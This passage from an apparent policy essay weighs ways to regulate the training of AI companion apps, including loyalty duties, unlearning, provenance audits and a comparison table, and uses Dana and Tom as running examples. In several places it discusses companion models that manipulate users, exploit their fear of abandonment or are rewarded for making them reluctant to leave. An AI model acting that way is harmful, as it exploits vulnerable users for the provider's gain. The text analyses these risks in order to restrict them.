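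Xu, Yue and colleagues used a test of this kind on their model before any unlearning. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test would pick the right one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to prove that a company trained on a particular conversation of Dana's. Results from thousands of users could show a pattern, but an auditor would need to compare them with results from similar chats that the model had definitely not been trained on. The test also wouldn't show what the model learned. An audit can show that a company used the chats lawfully even if the resulting model is very good at manipulating people.

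### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would replace detailed rules about data with a duty to the people who provide it. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to put their patients' or clients' interests ahead of their own in certain matters. The law professor Jack Balkin argues that companies collecting personal data should be "information fiduciaries", because people depend on them and are vulnerable to them. *Fiduciaries* (2020) reproduces his summary of the theory.

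Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog made a related proposal in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), aimed at companies that exploit people's trust for their own benefit. Under such a duty, a companion provider couldn't use Dana's fear of abandonment to sell her a subscription, even if she had accepted terms that allowed it. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, applies the idea to AI and would bar self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. Marks would place the duty on whoever puts the system in front of a vulnerable user, and only where the relationship justifies it. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* would also cover the company that trained the underlying model, though it concerns AI agents that carry out tasks for people.

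In *Symposium*, Khan and Pozen summarise the best-known objections, using Facebook as their example. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Unlike a doctor treating a patient, Facebook doesn't need people's secrets to run a network. Most users don't understand the relationship well enough to agree to it. They also doubt that the fiduciary label would help privacy laws survive free-speech challenges in US courts, and worry that it would distract lawmakers from Facebook's business model and market power.

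The objection about secrets is much weaker for companions. Dana's companion can't respond to her fear unless she mentions it, so confiding is part of the service, as it is with a doctor. The conflict with shareholders may also be smaller where users pay for the app themselves, though a subscription company still profits from keeping them attached. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) defends the proposal against the claim that it conflicts with corporate law. One reasonable answer is that directors already have to obey laws that reduce profits, such as pollution limits, and a duty to users would be another such law.

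The vagueness of loyalty is harder to deal with. If Dana wants to talk until four in the morning, loyalty could mean doing as she asks or telling her to get some sleep. Richards and Hartzog themselves ask whether loyalty means obedience or serving people's best interests. A later article, *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022), suggests adding specific rules in five areas, including personalisation and influence. For companions, such a rule might forbid a company from rewarding its model for making users reluctant to leave.

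A larger gap is that the company owes this duty to Dana but not to Tom. It could be loyal to Dana and still license its reward model to someone who uses it on strangers. Marks's proposed duty of confidentiality might close part of this gap, because it would bar the company from monetising what users share unless they agree. The company would need users' permission to sell a model trained on their confessions if the sale counts as monetising the confessions, but not if the duty covers only the information itself. A legislature that wanted to protect Tom would have to settle this in the law.

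### What restrictions cost and where they stop

Restricting the skill could make companions worse at helping people. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppressing medicine also made the models worse at biology, the most closely related subject they were meant to keep, although filtering alone had caused most of that loss. Comforting Dana and exploiting her overlap more than medicine and biology do. Both rely on the same ability to read her, so a company could hardly remove one without damaging the other.

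Restricting profiles also has drawbacks. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models trained to please an average user serve many people badly, and cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on one set of tests. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could enable psychological manipulation and would keep the same safety limits for everyone. A companion that forgot every conversation would be safer in some ways, but Dana would have to explain her fear to it again each night.

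If a model learns much more about people from intimate companion chats than from other text, keeping those chats out of training would protect Tom but could make companions noticeably worse at comforting Dana. If it learns little from them, leaving them out would do little good or harm. Developers can offset some of the loss with material written for the purpose, as Therabot's developers did. They could also pay volunteers who understand what the model will learn.

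A restriction on one company also leaves its rivals free to train as they like. Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall them or control further training. A fraudster could fine-tune such a model on leaked chats, even if the original developer had kept such data out of training. Restrictions on use apply to any model, since fraud is illegal whichever one the fraudster runs. But they work only against people the authorities can find.

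Restrictions on companion companies can still be useful. These companies hold far more reaction data than most fraudsters could collect, and their users trust them. Rules that keep them from training models to increase users' attachment, reusing the results in advertising, or selling reward data would address the easiest route to misuse. The table shows what each restriction would do if a company complied with it.

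| Restriction | Record | Profile | Skill | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping intimate chats out of training | Stays in storage | No effect | Prevents what the chats would add, but other data may teach it | No effect |
| Differential privacy for each user | Limits memorisation by the model; stored chats remain | No effect | Leaves lessons common to many users | No effect |
| Machine unlearning | May suppress memorised text; stored chats remain | Notes outside the model remain | May suppress it, but fine-tuning can restore it | No effect |
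| Model destruction order | Can require deletion | Can require deletion | Removes it from the company's models, not from others' copies | Ends use of the deleted models |
| No reward for engagement | No effect | No effect | Changes what the model learns to achieve | No direct effect |
| Separation from advertising and politics | Bars reuse in those products | Bars reuse in those products | Leaves it in the companion model | Blocks the listed uses |
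| Access rules | Limit who can read it | Limit who can read it | Limit who can obtain it | Bind licensees, not thieves |
| Provenance audit | Shows which chats the company trained on | No direct effect | Shows its possible sources, not its strength | Helps regulators enforce other rules |
| Duty of loyalty | Bars use against the user | Bars use against the user | Mostly untouched | Protects the company's own users, not strangers |
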